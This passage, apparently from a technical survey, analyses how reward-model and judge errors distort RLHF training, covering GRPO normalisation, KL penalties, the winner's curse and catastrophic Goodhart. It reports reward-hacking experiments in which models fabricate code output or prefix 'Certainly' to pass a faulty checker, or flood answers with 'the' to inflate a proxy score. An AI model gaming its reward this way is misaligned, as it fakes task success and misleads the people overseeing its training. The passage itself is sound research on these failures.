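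How much of a language-model judge's error repeats is measurable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts per item from the same judge and estimated how strongly its mistakes were correlated. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. When K errors all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

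K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent errors would. Five calls are therefore worth 1.04 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.3 at 0.7.

Using different judges helps more, but less than their number suggests. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers on a standard test of preference judgements. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.42, or about 2.4, independent judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so a mixed panel would cancel more error, although the frontier judges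 were more accurate than the open-weight one.

### Errors that accumulate over many steps

In tasks with many steps, the reward model scores every step and the policy maximises the sum. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In this sum, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

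Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a method for training simulated robots on noisy preferences, bound the error that a learned reward causes in Q. Let δ be the average size of the reward error, |e|, over the states and actions that the policy encounters. Then the average size of the error in Q, over the same states and actions, is at most

δ/(1 − γ).

In the proof, the error in Q is the reward error at this step plus γ times the expected error in Q at the next step. Let δ be the average size of the reward error, Δ the average size of the error in Q now, and Δ′ its average size one step later. Then Δ ≤ δ + γΔ′, and setting Δ′ = Δ gives the bound Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

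That last step requires that following the policy for one time step leave the distribution of states and actions unchanged, a condition the theorem does not state. This is true of the long-run distribution, if the policy settles into one. It is not generally true of discounted visits, a common alternative in which early steps count more. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the reward model errs only on the 300th step of each episode, the average error in Q over discounted visits is three times the bound δ/(1 − γ). With discounted visits, the bound still holds for the expected value at the start of an episode.

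For γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an average reward error of 0.1 allows an average error of 10 in Q. The actual error in Q depends on how the reward errors combine across steps. If every reward is too high by 0.1, every value is too high by 10 when episodes never end. This doesn't affect which action is best, because the value of every action rises equally. When episodes can end, the same error gives the policy an incentive to prolong them. If each step's error is instead +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, independently of the others, δ is still 0.1, but the discounted sum of the errors has a standard deviation of only 0.71. An error that always favours the same kind of behaviour can accumulate as the constant error does and also raise the values of some actions more than others.

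The bound applies only if δ is averaged over the states that the policy being evaluated visits. Suppose the reward error is 0.02 in familiar states and 1 in unfamiliar ones. A reference policy that spends 0.1% of its time in unfamiliar states has a δ of 0.021, which limits the error in Q to 2.1. A trained policy that spends 20% of its time there has a δ of 0.216, which raises the limit to 21.6. Held-out comparisons from the reference policy would not reveal this increase, just as they did not reveal that the feeding robot would carry the spoon behind someone's head.

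Replacing δ with the largest reward error anywhere gives a bound that holds for every policy. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound on the error in a policy's total reward, with a second term for errors in a learned model of the environment. The bound held in all 525 of the paper's simulated tests but was typically about 65 times the actual error. For a reward model that scores text, the largest error over all possible responses is also unknown and probably huge.

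Most training on single answers avoids this accumulation because it treats the whole response as one action with one score, so the reward error enters once. In a conversation with ten scored turns and no discounting, the average error in the total reward can be up to ten times the average error per turn.

### The gradient of the expected error

Training changes the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that most increases the average score. For one prompt, that direction is the policy gradient,

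∇E[r̂] = E[r̂(x, y)·∇log π(y|x)],

where y is a response from the current policy π and the derivatives are with respect to θ. The right side suggests how to estimate it: sample responses, and make each one more likely in proportion to its score. Substituting r̂ = r* + e gives

∇E[r̂] = ∇E[r*] + ∇E[e].

The bias of the policy gradient is therefore the gradient of the expected error. An error matters only if changing the policy changes how much of it the policy collects. A prompt-only shift contributes

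c(x)·E[∇log π(y|x)] = c(x)·∇Σ π(y|x) = c(x)·∇1 = 0,

with the sum running over all responses y. Even a large shift of this kind has no effect on training, but a small error that rises with the friendliness of the answer pushes the policy towards friendliness.

Suppose a policy answers the jumper question only with A or B and gives A with probability σ(θ). The derivative of the average reward with respect to θ is the reward gap between A and B multiplied by σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). When A and B are equally likely, the true gap of 1.0 gives a derivative of 0.25. The learned gap of 0.10 gives 0.025, so training still moves towards A, but a tenth as fast for the same step size. If 45% of raters had picked A and the reward model had learned the resulting gap of −0.20, the derivative would be −0.05, and training would move towards B.

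Timor and colleagues separate the effects of noise and bias on the gradient. Independent noise that averages to zero leaves the estimated gradient right on average. It adds variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/K when the estimate uses K sampled trajectories. For a fixed error, they show that the estimate's mean squared distance from the true gradient is

(variance from one trajectory)/K + ‖∇E[e]‖²,

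where E[e] is the expected total error along a trajectory. More trajectories reduce only the first term.

They also work out how to spend a fixed budget on noisy reward labels. If labelling one trajectory costs c and leaves noise of variance σ²(c), the noise adds variance to the gradient in proportion to c·σ²(c). Fewer, more careful labels are therefore better if doubling the spending per trajectory cuts the noise variance by more than half, and more, cheaper labels are better if it cuts the variance by less than half. This calculation assumes that cheaper labels are noisier but not more biased. If rushed raters also rely more on tone, cheaper labels bias the gradient further, and collecting more of them does not remove that bias.

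Automatic checks show how differently random and systematic errors act. Suppose a checker rewards wrong answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, its expected error is ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)p, and the gradient of the average score becomes

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·∇p.

With error rates of 10% and 20%, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its length. It reverses only if the two rates add up to more than 100%.

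Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error by training language models on arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models learned to put "Certainly" before mostly sound reasoning, but to use "python" they wrote code and made up its output.

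In both cases the gradient of the expected error pointed towards using the word. The damage depended on the average true advantage of the outputs containing the word, which Egashira and colleagues use to measure how much better those outputs are than others for the same problem. Words that were common at the start led to collapse if this average was negative, and tended to leave accuracy stuck at a lower level if it was positive. A checker's overall error rate at the start of training did not predict which would happen.

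### Subtracting the group mean

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples G responses to each prompt and compares their scores. It replaces each score with an advantage,

(r̂_i − mean(r̂)) / std(r̂),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Subtracting the mean removes any error that all G responses share, including a shift that depends only on the prompt, and leaves e_i − mean(e). *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that, because each response's own score is part of the mean, the expected difference is (G − 1)/G times the response's advantage over the policy's average, or 75% of it when G = 4. This factor is the same for every response and scales the reward and its error equally, so it acts like a smaller step size.

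Subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of reward, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) counts as a distortion. When the reward is learned from comparisons, this loses no information, because the comparisons never determined that level.

### Dividing by the group standard deviation

For a single prompt and a large group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the gradient. *SocialRL* (2026) proves this and finds that the remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. But training adds up gradients from many prompts, each with its own standard deviation, so the division changes how much each prompt contributes to the total.

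This can correct one kind of reward error, the inflated gaps between learned rewards on subjects that raters read more carefully. It also removes real differences in importance, so a prompt whose best and worst answers are nearly equally good counts as much as one where the wrong answer is dangerous.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores also magnifies errors on prompts where the responses are about equally good. Suppose the reward error is unrelated to the true reward and has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of two prompts. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second, the error accounts for 2% of the variance in scores on the first and 90% on the second. The division multiplies the second prompt's weight relative to the first by 6.4, and most of what the policy learns from the second prompt is error. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes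 this problem in image generators and calls it "illusory advantage". The reward models used to train them give similar images nearly identical scores, and the division turns the tiny differences into large advantages.

Random errors in pass/fail rewards also increase the standard deviation itself. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the training signal for a prompt is then proportional to

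(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)/√(μ(1 − μ)), with μ = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p.

If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time keeps 70% of its training signal under GRPO, but one that it answers correctly 2% of the time keeps only 31%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and false passes inflate that standard deviation when correct answers are rare. Without the division, both prompts would keep 70%. In an idealised model of GRPO, training on the noisy rewards still improves on the reference policy but reaches a lower final success rate than training on correct rewards.

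The division can even turn noise that averages to zero into a bias. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the outcome that occurred. This reward is noisy because the outcome is random, but its average is highest when the model predicts the true probability.

Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's predictions cluster around 70%. Each "yes" pushes the prediction up with strength 1/0.7, or 1.43, and each "no" pushes it down with strength 1/0.3, or 3.33. These balance on average, because 0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33. But all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the group's standard deviation is also larger after a "no", in the same proportion. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong. The prediction then keeps rising,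 because 70% of outcomes push it up and only 30% push it down.

The experiments matched this. In a simulation, models trained with GRPO moved to the highest available prediction whenever the true probability was above 50%, and to the lowest whenever it was below. The average difference between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When Bereket and Leskovec trained a language model on the results of real gene-editing experiments, the corresponding differences were 0.292 and 0.036. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, because it depended only on which side of 50% a prediction fell.

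According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), many implementations still divide by default. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division works as a step size that adapts to each prompt, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that dropping it makes gradients more variable. For a learned reward, the choice depends partly on which error is worse. Dividing helps if the main problem is that the reward's scale varies between prompts, but it hurts if many prompts have responses that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart.

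### Exponentially weighted values

Training with a KL penalty also involves an average that is not linear in the scores. The highest value that the penalised objective can reach on a prompt is β·log Z(x), or

V̂ = β·log E[exp(r̂/β)],

with the average over responses from the reference policy. Here, errors that average to zero do not cancel. With β = 0.5, an error of +0.5 multiplies a response's weight by 2.72, and an error of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.37. The average of the two is 1.54 instead of 1.

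If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, and independent of the true reward, then E[exp(e/β)] = exp(v/(2β²)). It follows that

V̂ = β·log(E[exp(r*/β)]·exp(v/(2β²))) = V* + v/(2β),

where V* is the value computed from the true reward. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the value is too high by 0.125 when β = 1, by 0.25 when β = 0.5 and by 1.25 when β = 0.1. The plain average of the scores is right in all three cases.

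Whatever the distribution of the errors, the average of V̂ over many refits of an unbiased reward model is at least V*, apart from the prompt-only shift, because V̂ is a convex function of the scores. Errors shared by all responses to a prompt do not inflate this average. If the errors are Gaussian and those on any two responses have correlation ρ, the average inflation falls to (1 − ρ)·v/(2β).

At small β, the formula relies on very rare responses. When β = 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the responses that carry most of the weight have errors around v/β = 2.5, or five standard deviations. About one response in 3.5 million has an error that large. An estimate from a few thousand samples would show much less inflation, and so would a reward model with bounded scores.

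If the noise comes from a judge that gives a new score at each call, averaging the scores from ten calls for each response before taking exponentials divides both v and the inflation by ten. Taking the exponential of each score before averaging leaves the full inflation of v/(2β), however many calls the developers make.

Since the inflation grows with v, it also distorts comparisons between values. Suppose a policy can open a conversation in two equally good ways, and developers estimate the value of each opening from the reward model's scores for the replies that might follow. The model's errors have a variance of 0.25 after the first opening and 1 after the second, which leads to an unfamiliar subject. With β = 0.5, the two estimates are too high by 0.25 and 1.0, so the second opening appears better by 0.75.

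## The expected true reward of responses that score highly

Best-of-N and training against the proxy both select responses for their high scores, so the quantity that matters to developers is E[r* | r̂ = s] for large s, the average true reward of responses that score s.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ, and the reward errors follow another with mean zero, independently of the true rewards. To find the average true reward at a given score, subtract from r* just enough of the score to leave a remainder that is unrelated to it. For any number k,

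Cov(r* − k·r̂, r̂) = Var r* − k·(Var r* + Var e),

which is zero when k = Var r*/(Var r* + Var e). Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages μ − kμ whatever the score. Adding back k·s gives

E[r* | r̂ = s] = μ + [Var r*/(Var r* + Var e)]·(s − μ).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this identity and shows that it holds approximately for independent errors with any other distribution, as long as the errors stay within a narrow range. The factor k is the reliability ratio introduced earlier, and the pull towards μ is called regression to the mean.

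When the true reward and the error have equal variances, k is 1/2. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 independent normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses scores 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 above the mean on average. Its true reward averages half of that, 1.77 above the mean, and the other half is error.

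| N | Score of the best response by proxy | Its true reward | True reward if r* were used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this model, the true reward still rises with N. Gao and colleagues point out that the identity alone therefore cannot explain their experiments, in which the true reward eventually fell (see the section on experiments).

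### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the recommended option is overestimated by 0.85 on average, even though each option's estimate is unbiased.

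The general argument needs neither normal distributions nor independence. Let b be the response with the highest true reward and w the one with the highest score. In every refit of the reward model, w scores at least as high as b. Averaging over refits of an unbiased reward model gives

E[r̂(w)] ≥ E[r̂(b)] = r*(b) ≥ E[r*(w)].

The winner's score therefore overstates its true reward on average, unless the truly best response, or one tied with it, always wins.

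The overstatement shrinks as the true rewards move apart, because the errors then less often determine which response scores highest. With two responses and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the overstatement is 0.56 when the true rewards are equal and 0.21 when they differ by 2. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some simulated figures but kept this pattern.

The winner's curse can inflate the highest score even when the response with that score is the right choice. If all the errors have the same variance, as in the table above, that response still has the highest expected true reward. The inflation matters when developers compare its score with something that wasn't selected the same way, such as a fixed threshold or the system already in use.

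*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this inflation. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. Accuracy with the final instructions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on other items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse, which strengthens the effect. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured change has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite passes only if the error exceeds 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. The error then averages 7.6 points, so an accepted rewrite appears, on average, to raise accuracy by 2.6 points when it actually lowers it by 5.

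### The posterior mean

The posterior mean of a response y is E[r*(y) | D], its average true reward given the preference data D and a prior distribution over true rewards. This average is taken over the true rewards that might have produced D, whereas unbiasedness concerns a score's average over the datasets that might have been collected, with the true reward held fixed.

In an appendix, Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy's average posterior mean equals its average true reward, however the policy uses the data. In their model, a prompt x determines which responses are admissible, and the policy chooses response y with probability π(y | D, x). Hold D and x fixed. The policy has no other information about the rewards, so its choice is independent of them, and

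E[r*(chosen) | D, x] = Σ π(y | D, x)·E[r*(y) | D, x],

with the sum running over admissible responses. Aouad and colleagues assume that the prompt is independent of both the rewards and the data, so E[r*(y) | D, x] is just the posterior mean E[r*(y) | D]. Averaging both sides over D and x gives

E[r*(chosen)] = E[posterior mean of the chosen response].

This applies to every rule for choosing a response based on the data, including always taking the one with the highest posterior mean. Selection adds no bias because the posterior mean already accounts for everything the rule could use. So no rule using the same data can get a higher expected true reward than taking the response with the highest posterior mean.

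The identity requires two conditions that are hard to meet. First, the policy must choose responses using only the data. A language model has also learned from its pretraining text, which contains evidence about which answers are good. If the reward model's posterior does not account for that evidence, the identity need not hold for the language model's answers.

Second, the average runs over true rewards drawn from the prior, so the prior has to be right. Suppose developers assume that true rewards have a variance of 1, but the actual variance is 0.25, and the errors have a variance of 1. The best of 100 responses then scores 2.80 above the mean. The developers halve this and expect a true reward 1.40 above the mean, but the correct factor is 0.2, which gives 0.56.

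### When shrinkage changes the choice

Pulling scores towards the prior mean is called shrinkage. If every error has the same variance, it moves all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order alone. With unequal variances, the order can change. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One response scores 3 with an error variance of 4, perhaps because the comparisons included few responses like it. Another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their posterior means are

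3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

The response with the lower score is the better choice, and if the errors are independent, its true reward is higher with probability 84%. The noisier response would need a score of 8 to be an equally good choice.

Searching over many responses makes the problem worse, because the noisiest responses produce most of the extreme scores. Among 100 responses, half with each error variance, the highest raw score averages about 5.0 and nearly always belongs to a noisy response, whose true reward averages about 1.0. The response with the highest posterior mean has a true reward averaging about 2.0, as its posterior mean predicts.

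An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response and doesn't estimate the variance of its error, so developers have to estimate that variance separately, for example from how much several reward models disagree.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage made the reported gains more accurate but did less to improve the choice of rewrites. With 16 test items, the winning rewrites' measured advantage over the other candidates was about 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage cut this error to 0.6 points. But over whole runs, a rule that accepted rewrites by their posterior mean did no better than one that accepted any rewrite with a higher score. The runs reused the same test items many times, which the theory behind the rule does not cover.

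### Accurate models that still overpromise

An accurate model does not necessarily avoid the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a counterexample with no noise and unlimited data. A decision-maker chooses a treatment strength t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. The decision-maker has data spread evenly over all strengths and fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line keeps rising up to t = 1, so the decision-maker picks t = 1, expects an outcome of (1 + t₀)·y_max/2 and gets 0.

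With t₀ = 0.99 and y_max = 1, the predicted outcome is 0.995. The line explains 96% of the variance in outcomes, and its mean squared error is only 0.003. Checking the decision with a second line fitted to fresh data does not help, because the second line is identical to the first.

The posterior-mean identity does not apply here because the model is misspecified. The decision-maker considers only straight lines, which in effect gives the true curve a prior probability of zero.

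Bastani and colleagues call this model calibrated because its predictions are nearly always close to the truth. It doesn't meet the stricter definition given earlier. For the top 1% of strengths, which is the range the decision comes from, the predictions average 0.99 but the outcomes average 0.5.

If the proxy were calibrated at every score on the reference policy's responses to each prompt, so that responses with score s had an expected true reward of s, it would also be calibrated on the responses best-of-N picks. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so its picks with score s have the same distribution as the reference policy's responses with that score. The same is true of the best policy under a KL penalty, because it reweights the reference policy's responses by score alone.

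Real training can also change the mix of responses that receive a given score. Suppose that half of the responses scoring 1 are confident and have a true reward of 0, while the other half are cautious and have a true reward of 2. The score is calibrated, since the average true reward is 1, but a policy that shifts towards the confident responses gets an average true reward below 1 while its score stays the same.

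Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which the model could represent the truth, but regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce, produces an arbitrarily large false gain. Posterior means are pulled in a similar way, but the two results are compatible. The identity averages over all the truths that the prior allows, while the counterexample fixes one truth for which the regularisation works badly.

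Their larger test simulated assigning refugees to cities, with employment set up so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, and one of the teams has since supported its own with estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. In a sample of 55 papers from *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions using a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions. Evaluating a policy with the reward model it was trained against has the same weakness.

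### Errors that depend on the true reward

The reward error is often related to the true reward. Let c be the covariance of r* and e. Then Cov(r*, r̂) = Var r* + c and Var r̂ = Var r* + Var e + 2c, so the slope in the identity becomes

(Var r* + c)/(Var r* + Var e + 2c).

This is exact when r* and e are jointly normal. Otherwise it is the slope of the best straight-line fit.

The slope can exceed 1. If randomly flipped labels shrink the learned rewards to half the true rewards, the errors are negative for good responses and positive for bad ones. The slope is then 2, and high scores understate the true reward.

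When c is below −Var r*, the slope is negative, and responses with higher scores are worse on average. Since the size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, this can happen only if the error varies more than the true reward. For example, with Var r* = 1, Var e = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. The scores have the same spread as in the first example, so the best of 100 responses still scores 3.55 above the mean, but its true reward averages 0.89 below the mean.

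This can happen when a reward model gives higher scores for something that makes responses worse. Suppose each unit of padding lowers the true reward by 1 but raises the score by 1. Everything else about a response adds the same amount to both, and that amount has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to padding. If padding has a variance of 0.25 across responses, the slope is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. If its variance is 4, the slope is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6. The same reward model therefore goes from ranking responses usefully to ranking them backwards as the variance of padding grows.

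#### Errors that vary in size

An error that averages zero at every level of true reward can still spoil the selection if it is larger for bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, all normally distributed. If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The highest score among wrong answers catches up with the highest among correct ones at roughly

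N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives an N of about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it gives about 3,000. These values indicate only the scale of N at which the turn happens, not the best N.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general result for bounded true rewards. If the errors are normal and their variance is largest at one particular level of true reward, the average true reward of best-of-N approaches that level as N grows. This is because, for a very high score s, a larger variance raises the log-probability of the error needed to reach it by an amount of order s², while a higher true reward raises it only by an amount of order s. If the variance is largest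 for bad responses, best-of-N with a large enough N does worse than picking a response at random. This happened in some of their simulations, and in one of them the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example with unbounded rewards. The true reward r* is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when r* lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. The paper states that the average true reward of responses above a score threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, the top of the interval, because responses there need the smallest error to reach the threshold. The paper's point still holds, because the average true reward levels off as the threshold rises.

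### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can also fail when the errors are independent of the true reward, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Student's t and the lognormal are examples.

Suppose half of all responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. If a response scores s, its error is s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is wrong. The odds that it is correct are the error's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives the resulting probability for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

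| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A normal density falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of error. An error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence that the response is correct. The Laplace density falls by the same factor for each extra unit, so raising the score above 1 adds no further evidence. Under Student's t, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the response is correct.

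Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true rewards. As the score grows, E[r* | r̂ = s] approaches

E[r*·exp(λr*)]/E[exp(λr*)],

where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density eventually falls. For normal errors λ is infinite and the limit is the highest possible reward. For Laplace errors the limit is a plateau between the mean and the maximum, and for heavy-tailed errors λ is 0 and the limit is the mean, E[r*].

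Kwa and colleagues proved two related theorems about responses that score above a threshold t. Both require the error to be independent of the true reward and the true reward to have a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It assumes that the error is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as one error does, because a single huge error is usually responsible. It also assumes that the true reward has a much thinner tail: for some p > 1,

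t^p·P(r* > t)/P(e > t) → 0.

Then E[r* | r̂ ≥ t] approaches E[r*] as t grows, so responses selected for extreme scores are no better than average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof divides responses by their true reward. For ordinary true rewards, the error needed for a high score is close to t, where the tail of the error distribution is so flat that small differences in true reward barely matter. Exceptionally high true rewards are too rare compared with large errors to affect the average. A fairly high true reward combined with a fairly large error is also rarer than a huge error alone.

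Theorem 6 covers errors with thin tails. If P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) → 0 as t → ∞ and the true reward has no upper bound, then E[r* | r̂ > t] grows without limit. Normal errors meet the tail condition, but Laplace errors do not, because their ratio stays constant.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536. When the error had finite variance, its standard deviation was 1 and the true reward's was 2, so the error made up only a fifth of the variance in scores. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising as N grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked and then declined, and in five of six combinations the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 responses.

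### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty helps little when scores have a heavy tail, because the average score can then increase by an arbitrarily large amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence (Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 1).

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability x⁻³. A policy that moves 1% of its probability onto responses scoring above 1,000 raises its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Moving 0.001% onto responses scoring above a million also adds about 15, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores are normally distributed instead, a divergence of 0.15 can raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations, and one of 0.0003 by at most 0.024. More generally, Theorem 2 shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity over the policy's responses must approach its reference value as the divergence goes to zero.

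Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which write one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and reward errors give the proxy a heavy tail, some policies have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true reward no better than the reference policy's. These results do not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

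These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. When the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, E[exp(r̂/β)] is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence than to drive the divergence to zero. They think a catastrophic outcome is likely when developers cap the divergence or hold it at a target by adjusting the penalty. Bounding the scores rules out the catastrophe, but it can misrepresent goals in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading profits.

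Thin-tailed, independent errors are much less harmful. The weight that the best policy under the penalty gives each response splits into two factors:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β).

If r* and e are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of the errors but not that of the true rewards. The policy's average true reward is then the same as if it had been trained on r* with the same β. As β approaches zero, this average grows without limit if the true reward is unbounded, which is Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4. However, the policy moves further from the reference policy than it would with the true reward. For normal distributions with equal variances, the KL divergence is twice as large. The argument also requires E[exp(r̂/β)] to be finite for every β. Normal errors meet this condition, but errors with exponential tails violate it once β is small enough, although Kwa and colleagues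 count them as light-tailed.

Best-of-N cannot exploit heavy tails as easily, because it makes no response more than N times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, which includes some heavy tails when θ is below 1. The reward that best-of-N can reach is then at most of order (log N)^(1/θ). This limits the score, but by Theorem 5 the true reward can still fall back to the mean.

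### The tails of actual reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

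They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only 2.24 and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

To see what a heavy tail would do, they added a heavy-tailed error based on the number of times "the" appeared in a text and trained a small model with a KL target. The proxy reward passed a billion as the model filled its answers with "the".

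The measurements cover two small models that are now old, and they describe the tail of r̂ rather than the tail of the error. When the score is light-tailed, the error usually is too, but the error may still depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

Gui and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the true reward of high-scoring responses directly, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the scores for their prompt. The expected true reward of best-of-N is

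∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

If Q never falls as u rises, increasing N never lowers the expected true reward. As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1, so the top 1% of scores gets 47% of the weight when N = 64, compared with 1% when N = 1. A reward model can therefore do well on tests that average over all responses and still fail on the high-scoring responses that best-of-N selects.

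Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model in public data with 32 responses per prompt. Failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, no combination of benchmark and reward model showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as N rose.

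The clear failure occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given the answers to one of the benchmarks without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format, accuracy no longer clearly fell, so the missing question alone does not explain the failure.

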